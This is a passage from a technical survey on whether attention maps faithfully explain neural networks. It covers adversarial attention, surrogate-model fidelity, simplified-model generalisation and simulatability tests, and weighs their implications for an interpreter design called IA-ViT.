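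With λ = 0, the second model is simply a copy, trained like IA-ViT's interpreter to give another model's answers. Wiegreffe and Pinter report the results for a range of values. The table compares λ = 0 with λ = 0.001, and measures the distance between attention weights by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and at most 0.693. (Moving the attention from "dull" to "a" in the example above gives 0.31.)

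| Dataset | Distance between weights, plain copy | Distance, adversary | Output difference, plain copy | Output difference, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0.043 | 0.615 | 0.011 | 0.022 |
| SST | 0.075 | 0.623 | 0.032 | 0.038 |
| Anaemia | 0.056 | 0.576 | 0.008 | 0.030 |
| Diabetes | 0.098 | 0.646 | 0.012 | 0.051 |

The plain copies ended up with attention weights close to the original's, although their loss had no term for matching them. Tutek and Šnajder suggest a reason: a model trained to repeat another's mistakes is likely to pick up similar patterns in the data, and so similar attention. This lends some support to the hope behind IA-ViT, but these copies had the same architecture as the original, while IA-ViT's interpreter is built differently from its predictor and reads different tokens.

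The adversaries show that models with similar outputs can have very different attention weights, so comparing outputs alone would not reveal the difference. On IMDb, the adversary's probabilities differ from the original's by only 0.022 on average, and its F1 is 0.905, yet its attention weights are almost as different from the original's as possible.

Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention is easy to manipulate on most of these datasets, though less easy than Jain and Wallace's search suggested. That search chose weights separately for each text, which allowed a much larger change in attention for the same change in output. On diabetes, divergence also lowered the adversary's F1 to 0.690.

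#### A simple network guided by frozen weights

In the last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether attention weights are useful to another model. They built a simple network that processes each word without seeing its neighbours, then averages the results using fixed weights. They trained it with weights from different sources and compared the F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
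|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary (λ = 0.001) | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the simple network did better with the ordinary LSTM's weights than with weights it learned for itself. It did much worse with the adversary's weights, except on anaemia. The diabetes result, 0.503 against 0.753, is not a clean comparison, because that adversary was already a poorer classifier than the original. IMDb is better evidence because the adversary there was as accurate as the original, but its weights gave the simple network an F1 of 0.700, well below the 0.863 it reached with flat weights.

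So the LSTM's attention weights are not arbitrary. They tend to highlight words that help with the task even when a model reads those words in isolation. This does not show that the LSTM itself relied on them.

The adversary uses its attention weights to compute its prediction, just as the ordinary LSTM does. If its hidden state for "was" contains the information from "waste", it can attend to "was" and still predict the correct label. The simple network receives only the word "was", so the same weights are useless to it. The ordinary LSTM's hidden states also combine information from different words, so it could do the same to a smaller extent and still pass the test.

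The attention weights could also encode the LSTM's prediction. An LSTM could attend to "a" when it recognises a review as negative and to "the" when it recognises one as positive. The simple network, which trains with these weights, would learn that an emphasised "a" means a negative review. It would score well, although neither word is evidence of sentiment. The same weakness let L2X encode a digit in the position of one pixel. Nothing suggests that the LSTMs here did this, but a high score can't rule it out.

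### What the mathematics of one layer adds

Both sides had relied on experiments. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, instead worked out formulas for a small transformer with one attention layer, in which the class token's query determines the weights. With a single head, its score is

f = Σₜ αₜ (w · vₜ)

where vₜ is the value vector of word t and w holds the last layer's coefficients. Apart from the constant, this is the form that IA-ViT's interpreter would have under the most favourable reading of its design.

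The gradient of this score with respect to the vector eₜ that enters the layer for word t has two parts:

αₜ W_vᵀ w + (αₜ/√d) · [w · (vₜ − Σₛ αₛ vₛ)] · W_kᵀ q

W_v and W_k are the matrices that produce values and keys, q is the class token's query, and d is the length of a key. The first part describes how a small change in the word alters what it contributes, and the second describes how the change alters the attention it receives. Both parts contain αₜ, so attention and gradients should correlate to some extent in such a model. But both parts also contain w, which isn't used to compute the attention weights.

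*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* also derives what LIME would return for this model. LIME replaces random words with a placeholder, and for long texts without repeated words its coefficient for word t is approximately

(3/2) · [αₜ (w · vₜ) − α′ₜ (w · v′ₜ)]

where α′ₜ and v′ₜ are the weight and value of a placeholder in the same position. If the placeholder contributes nothing, the coefficient is 1.5 times the word's own contribution to the score. As in the earlier example with three patches, the word with the smallest attention weight can then rank highest, and one with a larger weight can count against the label.

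Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME can reveal more than attention weights alone. This is convincing for their model, since the weights omit a factor that affects the answer. They are cautious about deeper networks, where approximation errors could build up across layers. Their formulas also start from vectors that each represent one word and its position. In IA-ViT, the vectors entering the interpreter have passed through 12 layers of mixing, so the same formulas would show which final patch tokens mattered to the interpreter, but not which parts of the image did.

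### Attempts to train more faithful attention

If similar hidden states are the problem, training could keep them apart. Mohankumar and colleagues tried this in two ways. Their Orthogonal LSTM removes from each hidden state the component along the average of the earlier ones. Their Diversity LSTM adds the average cosine to the loss, which penalizes similar hidden states. On IMDb, the Diversity LSTM reduced this cosine from 0.69 to 0.08, while accuracy fell from 89.5% to 88.5%.

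Shuffling the weights then changed the outputs much more, and attention agreed better with gradients on most datasets. On Yelp, the correlation between attention and gradients rose from 0.55 to 0.79, and the share of attention on punctuation fell from 28.6% to 3.1%. The correlation fell slightly, from 0.58 to 0.51, on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. People preferred the new maps in 72.3% of the Yelp examples, but this is evidence only of plausibility.

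Making the hidden states differ from one another doesn't ensure that each one describes its own word. If an LSTM moved every word's information one place to the right, its hidden states would be just as diverse, but the attention map would mark the wrong words. Tutek and Šnajder address this more directly. One of their methods penalises the squared distance between each hidden state and its input word's vector. Another trains the network to predict masked words from their context as a second task.

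With the distance penalty, shuffling the attention weights on IMDb lowered F1 by 43.3 points, compared with 13.4 without the penalty, so the predictions depended much more on attention. With the weights intact, the penalty lowered F1 only from 88.3 to 87.1. Tutek and Šnajder still warn that the method is not foolproof, and that one bad explanation could do harm where people base decisions on it.

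They also ran a small experiment with deeper networks, which they call far from conclusive. In ordinary LSTMs on IMDb, shuffling lowered the score by 13.4 points with one layer, 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three. If the same happens in transformers, attention placed on top of 12 layers might have very little influence on the answer.

*Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (2020) addresses codes, which it calls combinatorial shortcuts, rather than mixing. It proposes training first with random attention weights, so that the rest of the model can't learn to read the label from the pattern of attention.

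### Where the dispute stands

Few researchers now treat attention weights as an explanation without further testing. Kadem and Zheng (2026) review the dispute in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* and conclude that attention can suggest what a model relies on, but that confirming it requires changing the model and observing the result. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* takes a similar view, noting that different attention weights can produce the same output.

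*Concept-Grounded Attention* (2026), which describes a way to steer attention in text generation, treats a change in the weights as necessary but not sufficient evidence that the model's writing has changed. This caution seems justified, because in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026), Dangal and Shakya increased language models' attention to certain words by 16% to 24% with almost no benefit.

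Some researchers still report faithful weights. *CVTA* (2026) introduces a model that predicts irregularly timed measurements. When its developers set the attention weights of the three most attended variables to zero, the squared error on medical data rose by 0.0417 (95% confidence interval 0.0415 to 0.0420), which they take as evidence of faithfulness. The narrow interval shows that the model uses these weights, but masking any three variables might increase the error, so the result means little without a comparison to masking three variables chosen at random.

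In vision transformers, the debate is now about how to process the attention weights. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, defend attention as a useful signal once filtered. Their variant of Rollout keeps the heads separate and retains only unusually large values. On photographs of Mexican buildings, this raised the insertion-deletion gap from 0.503 to 0.544. A version that also multiplies the attention weights by gradients for the chosen label reached 0.596. The differences are modest, but the ranking fits the one-layer analysis, since gradients bring in the later layers that attention weights leave out.

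### Which tests would work on IA-ViT's interpreter

Qiang and colleagues could run nearly all of these tests on IA-ViT, but most would concern only the interpreter. Shuffling the interpreter's attention weights can't change the predictor's output, because the predictor doesn't use them. The weights therefore fail Jain and Wallace's second expectation as a direct explanation of the predictor, and no experiment is needed to show this.

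Shuffling the interpreter's attention weights, or making them all equal, would still show whether its answer depends on them, and would require no new training. In an ordinary ViT-B/16, a single final patch token is often enough to identify the object, so many of the 196 tokens may get similar scores, as the words did in "a dull film". If the interpreter agreed with the predictor just as often with shuffled weights, its attention map would not explain even the interpreter's answers.

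The test with different random starts can be adapted to IA-ViT by freezing the extractor and predictor and training several new interpreters. Retraining the whole model would produce a new predictor each time, and the maps might then differ because the predictors decide differently. If the new interpreters' maps disagreed about the same picture, at most one could accurately describe the frozen predictor.

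An adversarial interpreter would be the most informative of the tests that require training. With the extractor and predictor frozen, a second interpreter would minimise

L = L_kd − λ · D(α′, α)

where L_kd is the copying loss, α′ and α are the attention maps of the new and the original interpreter, and D is the distance between them for the same image. If the new interpreter matched the predictor's answers as often as the original while marking other patches, output agreement could not be a reason to trust either map. A failure to find one would be weaker evidence, since it might only mean that the search was poor.

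The guided network would also work for images, as a classifier that processes each square of the original picture separately and averages the results using the interpreter's weights. If the map marks useful squares, the classifier should do better with these weights than with uniform ones. But a map that always marked the animal would pass this test even if the predictor relied on the grass.

Only the comparison with leave-one-out scores involves the predictor. For pictures, this is in effect the procedure of Hesse and colleagues, who blank one patch at a time and correlate the drops in the score with the map. Unless several patches carry the same evidence, a low correlation would count against the interpreter's map, even if the map did well on the other tests.

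## Models that agree on answers but not on reasons

Leave-one-out tests can also compare two models by removing the same piece of input from both and checking whether their outputs change in the same way. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues at Meta did this for eleven language models in *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026). They wanted to know when an open model, whose coefficients anyone can download and inspect, can stand in for a closed one such as GPT-4o, which outsiders can only query.

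### Eleven models and 3,270 questions

The main test uses BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions about short passages, which the models answer with "true" or "false". For each question, Chlenski and colleagues record the model's log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "true" minus the logarithm of the probability of "false". They remove one sentence at a time and record how much the log-odds change. If a model gives "true" a probability of 0.9 and "false" 0.1, its log-odds are 2.20. If removing a sentence changes the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, the log-odds fall to 0.41, so the sentence's effect is 1.79.

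Each of the 55 pairs of models has two r² values (squared correlations), one for the log-odds and one for the effects of removal. An r² of 1 means that one model's numbers are a straight-line function of the other's, and an r² of 0 means that they have no linear relation. The median r² was 0.718 for the log-odds and 0.451 for the effects of removal, and the log-odds had the higher r² in every pair.

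Random variation in the models' outputs explains little of the gap, because repeated runs suggest that it would still allow an r² of at least 0.913. Some of the agreement on effects is trivial, though, because the sentences include the question, and removing the question pushes almost any model away from its answer. With only the sentences of the passage, the median was 0.404. Shuffling the effects among comparable sentences reduced it to 0.017, so the models do share some evidence. They share less when the researchers remove single words instead of sentences, with a median of 0.168 for the effects.

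### How much of the agreement comes from the correct answer

The figure of 0.718 is high partly because most of the models usually get the answer right. Suppose four questions have the answer "true", and two models give them log-odds of 4 and 4, 4 and 6, 6 and 4, and 6 and 6. Four more questions have the answer "false", with the same numbers but negative. Over all eight questions, r² is 0.92. Within either group of four it is 0, because one model's confidence doesn't predict the other's.

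This problem affects the effects of removal less, because each one is the difference between two log-odds for the same question, so most of the gap between "true" and "false" questions cancels out. Chlenski and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the correct answer held fixed.

| Questions | Median r², log-odds | Median r², effects of removal | Pairs in which log-odds agree better |
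|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 | 55 of 55 |
| Answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 | 52 of 55 |
| Answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 | 19 of 55 |
| Answer is "true", both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 | 3 of 55 |
| Answer is "false", both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 | 2 of 55 |

The gap narrows or disappears within one answer, and it reverses when both models are right. The last two rows need some caution because keeping only the questions both models get right removes every case where their log-odds have opposite signs, and a narrower range of values usually lowers a correlation.

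The study shows that pooled output agreement is largely agreement on the correct answer, as it probably is for IA-ViT's two heads. It does not show that models generally agree more on answers than on reasons, although even when both models are right, about half of the variation in the effects of removal is not shared.

### Attention that matches across models

Chlenski and colleagues could also read the attention weights of five open models. They averaged the weights over all heads and layers, then summed them for each sentence. Two models' attention agreed with a median r² of 0.904. But one model's attention had a median r² of 0.005 with the effects of removing sentences from another model's input.

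The second figure understates how well attention tracks importance. An attention weight is never negative, while a sentence can push the answer towards "true" or towards "false". Two sentences with effects of 2 and −2 matter equally, and attention could rightly give both a large weight without correlating with the effects. When the researchers ignored the direction of the effects, the median r² rose to 0.20. Part of that correlation comes from the question, which gets the most attention and has the largest effect. Within the passage, the median was 0.14. The researchers also measured how far the last layer's vector moves when a sentence is removed. This measure reached 0.43 on the same sentences, so the models' internals hold more information about importance than these attention weights do.

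IA-ViT's map could do better because it comes from one head trained to explain, rather than an average over hundreds of heads. But the result means that if several interpreters trained on one frozen predictor produced the same map, their agreement would not show that the map was right.

### When one model can explain another

Agreement varied widely between questions, which the medians don't show. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B, an open model, to explain GPT-4o, and ranked the questions by how strongly a single sentence of the passage supported Qwen's answer. In the top third, the same sentence had the largest effect on both models 82% of the time, compared with 47% for the other questions. Chance would give 29% in the top third. Choosing the sentence that shares the most words with the question gave 63%, so a second model isn't needed for much of the agreement. Qwen's confidence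 in its answer did not predict whether the two models would rely on the same sentence.

Qwen was much less useful for explaining mistakes. The researchers compared it with six target models, including GPT-4o, on questions from the top third that the target got wrong. The most influential sentence matched in 66% to 80% of cases, depending on the target, when Qwen gave the same wrong answer, but in 40% to 49% when Qwen was right. An interpreter that corrects a mistake is probably a poor guide to why the predictor made it, which is another reason to ask how many of the predictor's mistakes IA-ViT's interpreter repeats.

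### What carries over to a trained interpreter

None of these models learned by copying another, so 0.451 is not an estimate for IA-ViT. Copying probably brings two models' evidence closer. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) reports that students trained to copy a teacher used image regions more like the teacher's than independently trained students did, though how much more varied among three methods of copying. The feature extractor that IA-ViT's predictor and interpreter share should also bring their evidence closer.

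Yet matching a teacher's answers is not enough to make a student rely on the same evidence, since additional training objectives can bring the student's attribution maps closer to the teacher's. *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation* (2020) describes a loss that makes the two sets of maps match, which preserved the maps better than ordinary distillation. *Good Teachers Explain* (2024) also trains students to reproduce the teacher's explanations. Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces*, instead match the parts of the teacher's internal layers that matter for the task, and this also brought the students' maps closer to the teacher's.

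Training models to agree can also make their agreement less informative. Among the 55 pairs of language models, which nobody had trained to agree, those that agreed more on outputs also agreed more on the effects of removal, with a rank correlation of 0.94, so output agreement was a good way to choose among possible stand-ins. In FLINT, where training rewarded agreement, the settings that produced the most agreement also tended to produce empty explanations.

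Chlenski and colleagues' method would be easy to apply to IA-ViT. One could blank a patch, record the change in each head's log-odds, and correlate the changes separately for dog and cat pictures. But the two heads share their features, so a high correlation would not show that the attention map is a faithful explanation.

### Copies that match on average

An average over many inputs can hide where a copy fails. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) fitted simple surrogates in the regions around 50 points to explain a classifier that was almost undecided there. Close to those points, the mean squared difference between the surrogate's and the classifier's probabilities was 0.109, about twice the 0.054 for the whole region that the surrogate covered. In another experiment, changing how the surrogate's training samples were drawn altered its coefficients, which are the explanation,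 without a comparable change in how well it matched the classifier.

A surrogate can also match a model's predictions closely but miss what makes the model accurate. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to the network's predictions. The surrogate accounted for 92% of the variation in those predictions but only 67% of the variation in the actual costs. The network accounted for 87% of the variation in costs, and a linear model fitted directly to the costs accounted for 78%.

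As expected, the surrogate predicted the costs less accurately than the linear model fitted directly to them, since direct fitting already gives roughly the best linear predictor. The surrogate reproduced most of what the network did, but the network's advantage over a linear model lay in the remaining 8%. The surrogate can still describe the network's overall behaviour well, but it cannot explain why the network is better than a simpler model.

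Eshbaugh also trained a network on California house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income range. Within that range, the surrogate accounted for about 65% of the variation in the network's predictions. The figure was almost the same for the richest tenth but fell to 29% for the poorest tenth, though the training data excluded both. Nothing about the match in the middle range indicated which group the surrogate would fit poorly.

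### Simplified models on new kinds of input

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in small transformers in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They simplified one part of a trained model, rather than training a second one, and checked whether the simplified version still gave the same answers. Researchers often simplify models this way to make them readable.

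Their first task was to predict the next bracket in strings with 20 kinds of bracket and at most ten open at once. After "([]{}", the next closing bracket must be ")", because the round bracket is the only one still open. The transformers had two layers with one attention head each. The first head seemed to compute the depth at each position (the number of brackets still open), and the second used the depths to find the bracket that needed closing.

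The researchers then reduced the second head's queries and keys from 32 numbers to as few as four, keeping the directions in which they varied most on training strings. On new strings whose pattern of opening and closing had occurred in training, the simplified and original models almost always gave the same answer. On strings with new patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified model often gave a different answer. It still distinguished odd depths from even ones but represented the exact depth less clearly, so it could confuse depth 2 with depth 4.

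Friedman and colleagues also tested a simplification that erred in the opposite direction. It gave all of the second head's attention to the bracket with the largest weight. This version matched the original on new patterns, but on strings nested more deeply than in training it was slightly more accurate than the original, which got about 75% right. Studying only the simplified version would therefore lead someone to overestimate the original. On some deep strings, the original gave the correct bracket the most attention but still answered wrongly, apparently because it gave too much to other brackets. A reader who looks only at the largest weight on an attention map would miss this kind of error.

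They found similar gaps in larger models trained to continue Java code. Simplified heads matched the original less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The most sensitive head helped the model repeat words from earlier in the code. When that head was simplified, the model agreed with the original on 75% of repeated words in Java, but on as few as 61% in the other languages. They found no clear gap on more deeply nested Java code, so a copy does not always differ noticeably from its original on new kinds of input.

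These simplified models kept almost all of the original's components. IA-ViT's interpreter has its own attention layer and head, so it could differ more from its predictor on unfamiliar pictures.

### Attention as a predictor of behaviour on new inputs

Attention might still help predict what a model will do, even if it does not show how the model does it. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 270 small transformers that judged whether strings of round brackets were valid. Two rules fitted every training string equally well. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires the brackets to pair up in the right order. Both rules accept "(())" and reject "(()". Only the counting rule accepts "))((", and the training data contained no strings of that type.

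All 270 models got at least 99% of familiar strings right, so any two agreed on at least 98%. On 1,000 strings where the counting and nesting rules conflict, 66 models accepted every string, as the counting rule requires, while 28 rejected at least 90%, in line with the nesting rule. Another 18 used only the first bracket, a shortcut they did not follow on familiar strings. Models that agreed almost perfectly on familiar strings could therefore give opposite answers on new ones.

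Using only familiar strings, Li and colleagues then looked for attention heads that distinguished violations, the positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones, from all other positions. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the conflicting strings, but only 68% of the models that rejected most of these strings had such a head.

The forecasts were tested on held-out models by measuring how often a model that followed the nesting rule ranked above one that did not, where guessing would give 0.50. Forecasts based on the attention heads scored 0.85, while those based only on the model's size and one training setting scored 0.95. But for combinations of depth and training setting missing from the fitting data, the forecasts based on size and training setting scored only 0.54, while those based on the heads scored 0.73. Attention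 therefore added information mainly when the fitting data contained no similar models.

#### Whether the models relied on these heads

To test whether the heads helped models follow the nesting rule, Li and colleagues replaced all attention weights with equal ones. Models with violation-detecting heads, which always attend more to the violations, became worse at following the rule, as one would expect if the heads support it. Sign-matching heads attend to the violations if the string ends with too many closing brackets, and to the other positions otherwise. Models with these heads became better at following the rule, so their attention had been hindering the behaviour that it predicted.

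This reversal appears only when the researchers classify the heads by their behaviour on the conflicting strings. When they classified them by their behaviour on familiar strings, which the forecast is based on, flattening the attention tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types. A quarter of the sign-matching heads switched to favouring violations on the conflicting strings, which may explain the difference. This dependence on classification narrows the evidence that a head can predict a rule while suppressing it, and Li and colleagues call the result "a proof of existence".

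In a second, simpler task, they studied 79 language models that turn statements into questions, such as "My dog does dance" into "Does my dog dance?" In training, the first auxiliary verb was always the main one. In a sentence like "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the two differ, which shows which one a model moves. Heads that attended to the main auxiliary in familiar sentences predicted which models would move it in new ones, with a score of 0.76. Yet flattening those heads' attention changed the models' behaviour by less than one percentage point on average, so the models evidently didn't need the attention pattern that predicted their behaviour.

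The bracket experiment also complicates the proposal to shuffle the attention weights of IA-ViT's interpreter. Flattening the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on the conflicting ones, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). An interpreter whose answers on ordinary photographs stay the same after shuffling might still depend on its attention for a cow on a beach, so the test should include such pictures. It would also be hard to use IA-ViT's map as a forecast instead of an explanation. Li and colleagues could show that their heads were a reliable sign because they could check how hundreds of models behaved on new inputs, and no such record exists for IA-ViT.

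## Testing explanations by whether a student can predict the model

Li and colleagues used attention to predict how models would behave on new inputs. Some researchers judge every explanation's faithfulness by how much it helps an observer predict the model, a property they call simulatability.

IA-ViT's interpreter also simulates its predictor, but in a different sense, because it produces the predictor's answers itself and nobody has to use its map. If IA-ViT displayed a blank map, or the map of a different picture, its output agreement would stay the same. A simulatability test gives the explanation to someone else, who then has to predict the model's answers, and a blank map would not help them.

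### Learning with explanations, predicting without them

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, compare the situation to graduate admissions. An applicant can study earlier applications and the committee's decisions on them. If the committee had also given useful reasons, the applicant should be better at predicting its decisions on new applications. In their experiments, the committee is a trained network, the teacher, and the applicant is an untrained one, the student. The test has four steps:

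1. The teacher classifies a set of texts.
2. One student learns from the texts and the teacher's answers.
3. A second student of the same design also receives explanations, in which an attribution method has marked the 10% of words it ranks highest.
4. Both students predict the teacher's answers to new texts, without any explanations.

The correct labels play no part. The value of the explanations is the second student's output agreement with the teacher minus the first student's.

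Pruthi and colleagues withhold the explanations when they test the student, because an explanation can leak the answer. For example, a method could mark the first words of every positive review and the next few words of every negative one. A student that saw those marks during the test would predict the teacher perfectly without learning how it decides. L2X's single pixel leaks the answer in the same way, but the trick fails when new reviews have no marks. The researchers also rule out explanations that list all the teacher's coefficients, which would let the student reproduce the teacher, by allowing only explanations that people can read, such as marked words.

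The students learn from the marks in two ways. In attention regularisation, an extra loss trains the student to put more attention on the marked words. In multitask learning, the student also predicts which words are marked, using the same internal layers it uses to classify the text.

The main teacher was a version of BERT that judged film reviews with 93.5% accuracy. The table shows how often two of the students, a transformer and an LSTM, agreed with it. The transformer learned by attention regularisation. The LSTM had no attention layer and learned by multitask learning.

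| Marked words | Transformer, 1,000 reviews | Transformer, 2,000 reviews | LSTM, 4,000 reviews | LSTM, 8,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 92.6% | 71.1% | 85.1% |
| Random | 90.6% | 92.4% | 75.8% | 86.4% |
| Code for the answer | 82.8% | 88.3% | 77.4% | 85.7% |
| LIME | 91.3% | 92.6% | 77.1% | 87.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6% | 93.6% | 78.8% | 87.3% |
| Attention | 93.9% | 95.2% | 78.1% | 88.3% |

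Of the explanations tested, the teacher's attention helped the transformer student most. One objection is that this student learns through its own attention, which favours explanations made of attention. Pruthi and colleagues reply that attention was also among the best explanations for the LSTM student, which had no attention to regularise.

The reply is reasonable, but the LSTM's gains are less impressive than they look. With 4,000 reviews, attention raised its agreement by 7.0 points, but random marks raised it by 4.7 and the code for the answer by 6.3. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on information about the teacher in the marks. Predicting any marks at all may have made training more stable. Random marks are the better baseline, and attention beat them by about two points with either number of reviews.

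LIME did poorly here but came first when Pruthi and colleagues scored the same methods by removing words and running the teacher again. They point out that LIME learns from sentences with missing words, which the removal test also uses. Across methods, the rankings from the two tests had a correlation of only 0.39, and each test seems to give higher scores to explanations that resemble it.

A larger problem for the criterion is that the teacher is usually right, so marks that help a student learn what makes a review negative will raise its agreement with any good classifier, whatever evidence that classifier uses. In another experiment, people supplied both the labels and the marks, highlighting the passages that supported their verdict. With 600 reviews, these marks raised the student's accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5%. They would probably have helped a student imitate the BERT teacher too,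 although they contain no information about how BERT works.

### An explainer trained to help the student

In 2022, Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues, in *Learning to Scaffold*, turned this test into a way of training explanations. Their explainer combines the attention heads of a finished teacher. For each head h, it takes the raw attention scores, before softmax, and averages what each token receives from all the others. With sₕ for the resulting list of averages, the map is

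e = softmax(Σₕ λₕ sₕ)

The weights λₕ, one for each head, are zero or positive, add up to 1 and stay the same for every input. They are the only part of the explainer that training changes.

Training alternates between the student and the explainer, while the teacher stays fixed. The student takes a step towards matching the teacher's answers and the explainer's maps. The explainer is then updated so that, after such a step, the student predicts the teacher's answers better without seeing any maps. In IA-ViT, by contrast, the copying loss trains the interpreter to match the predictor's answers, and no loss depends on whether the map is useful to anyone.

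Fernandes and colleagues tested the method on film reviews and on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs with 100 labels. For the photographs, the teacher was a vision transformer with the same size, patches and kind of pretraining as IA-ViT's extractor. The table gives each student's median agreement with its teacher over five training runs.

| Explanation | 500 reviews | 2,000 reviews | 2,250 photographs | 9,000 photographs |
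|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 84.8% | 81.2% | 85.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 83.0% | 84.2% | 80.2% | 85.0% |
| Attention, last layer | 80.9% | 91.5% | 82.3% | 85.3% |
| Attention, all layers | 83.0% | 90.1% | 82.5% | 85.9% |
| Learned explainer | 91.5% | 92.8% | 83.1% | 86.0% |

With 500 reviews, the learned maps cut the disagreement between student and teacher from 18.3% of new reviews to 8.5%. The gains on photographs were much smaller. With 9,000 photographs, the learned explainer did no better than a plain, untrained average over all the heads.

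Every student in these experiments had to imitate the maps, including those made from gradients, with its own attention. The poor results for integrated gradients may therefore reflect how hard such maps are to imitate. The learned explainer's results also depended on its design. In a third task, scoring the quality of translations, the student's scores had a correlation of 0.863 with the teacher's when the explainer's weights came from sparsemax, a function that sets most of them to zero. With softmax weights, the correlation was 0.744, lower than the 0.772 that a student reached without explanations.

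Three volunteers judged the learned maps for photographs to be closest to how they would explain a similar decision. This suggests the maps are plausible, and it fits the suspicion that the maps that help a student most are those that teach the task well. Fernandes and colleagues advise caution about judging explanations by simulatability alone.

They also report that in earlier work by Treviso and Martins, where the student received the explanation as its input, the explainer sometimes learned to mark only punctuation or common words as a code for the label. Testing the student without explanations removes the reward for such codes.

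### Attribution maps inside a translation model

In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) used explanations more directly, inserting attribution maps from a trained translation model into the attention layers of an untrained student. Each map gives every source word a score for each word of the translation. The student combined the map with its own raw attention scores, and multiplying the two worked best.

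The table shows how closely the student reproduced the teacher's English translations when it multiplied by the maps. The measure is BLEU, which scores shared word sequences from 0 to 100.

| Maps from | German | French | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No maps | 54.6 | 53.4 | 59.5 |
| GradientSHAP | 59.7 | 58.7 | 66.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 67.3 | 75.8 | 72.4 |
| Layer gradient × activation | 70.0 | 76.5 | 75.6 |
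| Value zeroing | 74.2 | 83.0 | 82.8 |
| Attention | 75.4 | 82.9 | 81.6 |

Value zeroing replaces one token's value vector with zeros, keeps the attention weights fixed, and measures how much another token's vector changes direction. It therefore accounts for the value vectors, which attention weights leave out. It did about as well as attention in this test.

These gains are far larger than those in the other student tests, but this student also received the maps during the test. The teacher's maps were computed for the finished translation, with one column for each English word. If the first three columns point to German words 1, 4 and 2, the student learns the order in which to translate them. Nourbakhsh and colleagues call this an oracle setting and use the scores only to compare methods. But the setting also biases that comparison, because a method whose maps reveal more of the translation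 will score higher.

The controls were random maps and nearly diagonal ones. Both made the student worse, lowering its BLEU score against human translations from German from 25.8 to 23.0 with random maps and to 21.6 with nearly diagonal ones. So the useful maps must contain relevant information, but that information could be about the answer instead of the teacher's reasons for it.

A leak is more likely given where the maps helped. Their shape suits cross-attention, the layers in which English words attend to the source words, but they rarely helped there and often did harm. The large gains came in the encoder, where the source words attend only to one another, so the column for the third English word lines up with the third German word. A student that benefits from a mismatched map is probably not using it as an account of which words mattered. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suggest that the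 maps give the encoder information about words still to come.

#### Whether the design favours attention

Nourbakhsh and colleagues also looked into why some methods helped the student more than others. They trained a separate transformer, the Attributor, to reconstruct each method's maps from a sentence and its translation. The more accurately it recovered the three highest-scoring source words for each translated word, the more that method's maps had helped the student, with correlations from about 0.88 to 0.97. Attention maps were the easiest to reconstruct. The researchers concluded that the student benefits from maps it can imitate.

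This is strong evidence that the ranking depends on the student. A faithful map would score low if its form were hard for a transformer to use. The choice of layer may also matter. Layer gradient × activation beat the other gradient methods, but its maps came from the encoder's last layer, while the other methods' maps came from the first.

Even an explanation made from attention may not help the student. A larger teacher, mBART, placed most of its attention on the last source token. The German student did slightly worse with mBART's attention maps than with no maps, whether the maps were added, averaged in or used as a replacement. Value zeroing maps from the same teacher helped the student a great deal.

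### Predicting language models from their own explanations

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a language model's written explanation of its answer helps an observer, another language model, predict how the first model will answer an altered question. For example, the first model reads a patient's details, answers whether the patient has heart disease and explains why. The observer sees the question, the answer and an altered question, such as one in which the patient is older. It predicts the first model's answer to the altered question, first without the explanation and then with it.

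This design has its own protection against leaks. In both conditions, the observer knows the original answer and has to predict the answer to a different question, so an explanation that merely encodes the original answer doesn't help the observer predict the new one.

Mayne and colleagues used 7,000 pairs of yes-or-no questions from seven datasets, including ones on income, breast cancer and moral dilemmas. In six of the datasets, both questions describe real records that differ in at most two features, which avoids medically absurd patients. The score is the share of the observer's possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

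G = (a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀)

where a₀ is the observer's accuracy without the explanation and a₁ its accuracy with it. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%, averaged over five observers, so G is 9.55 / 27.5, or about 35%. Across 18 models, G ranged from 11% to 37%.

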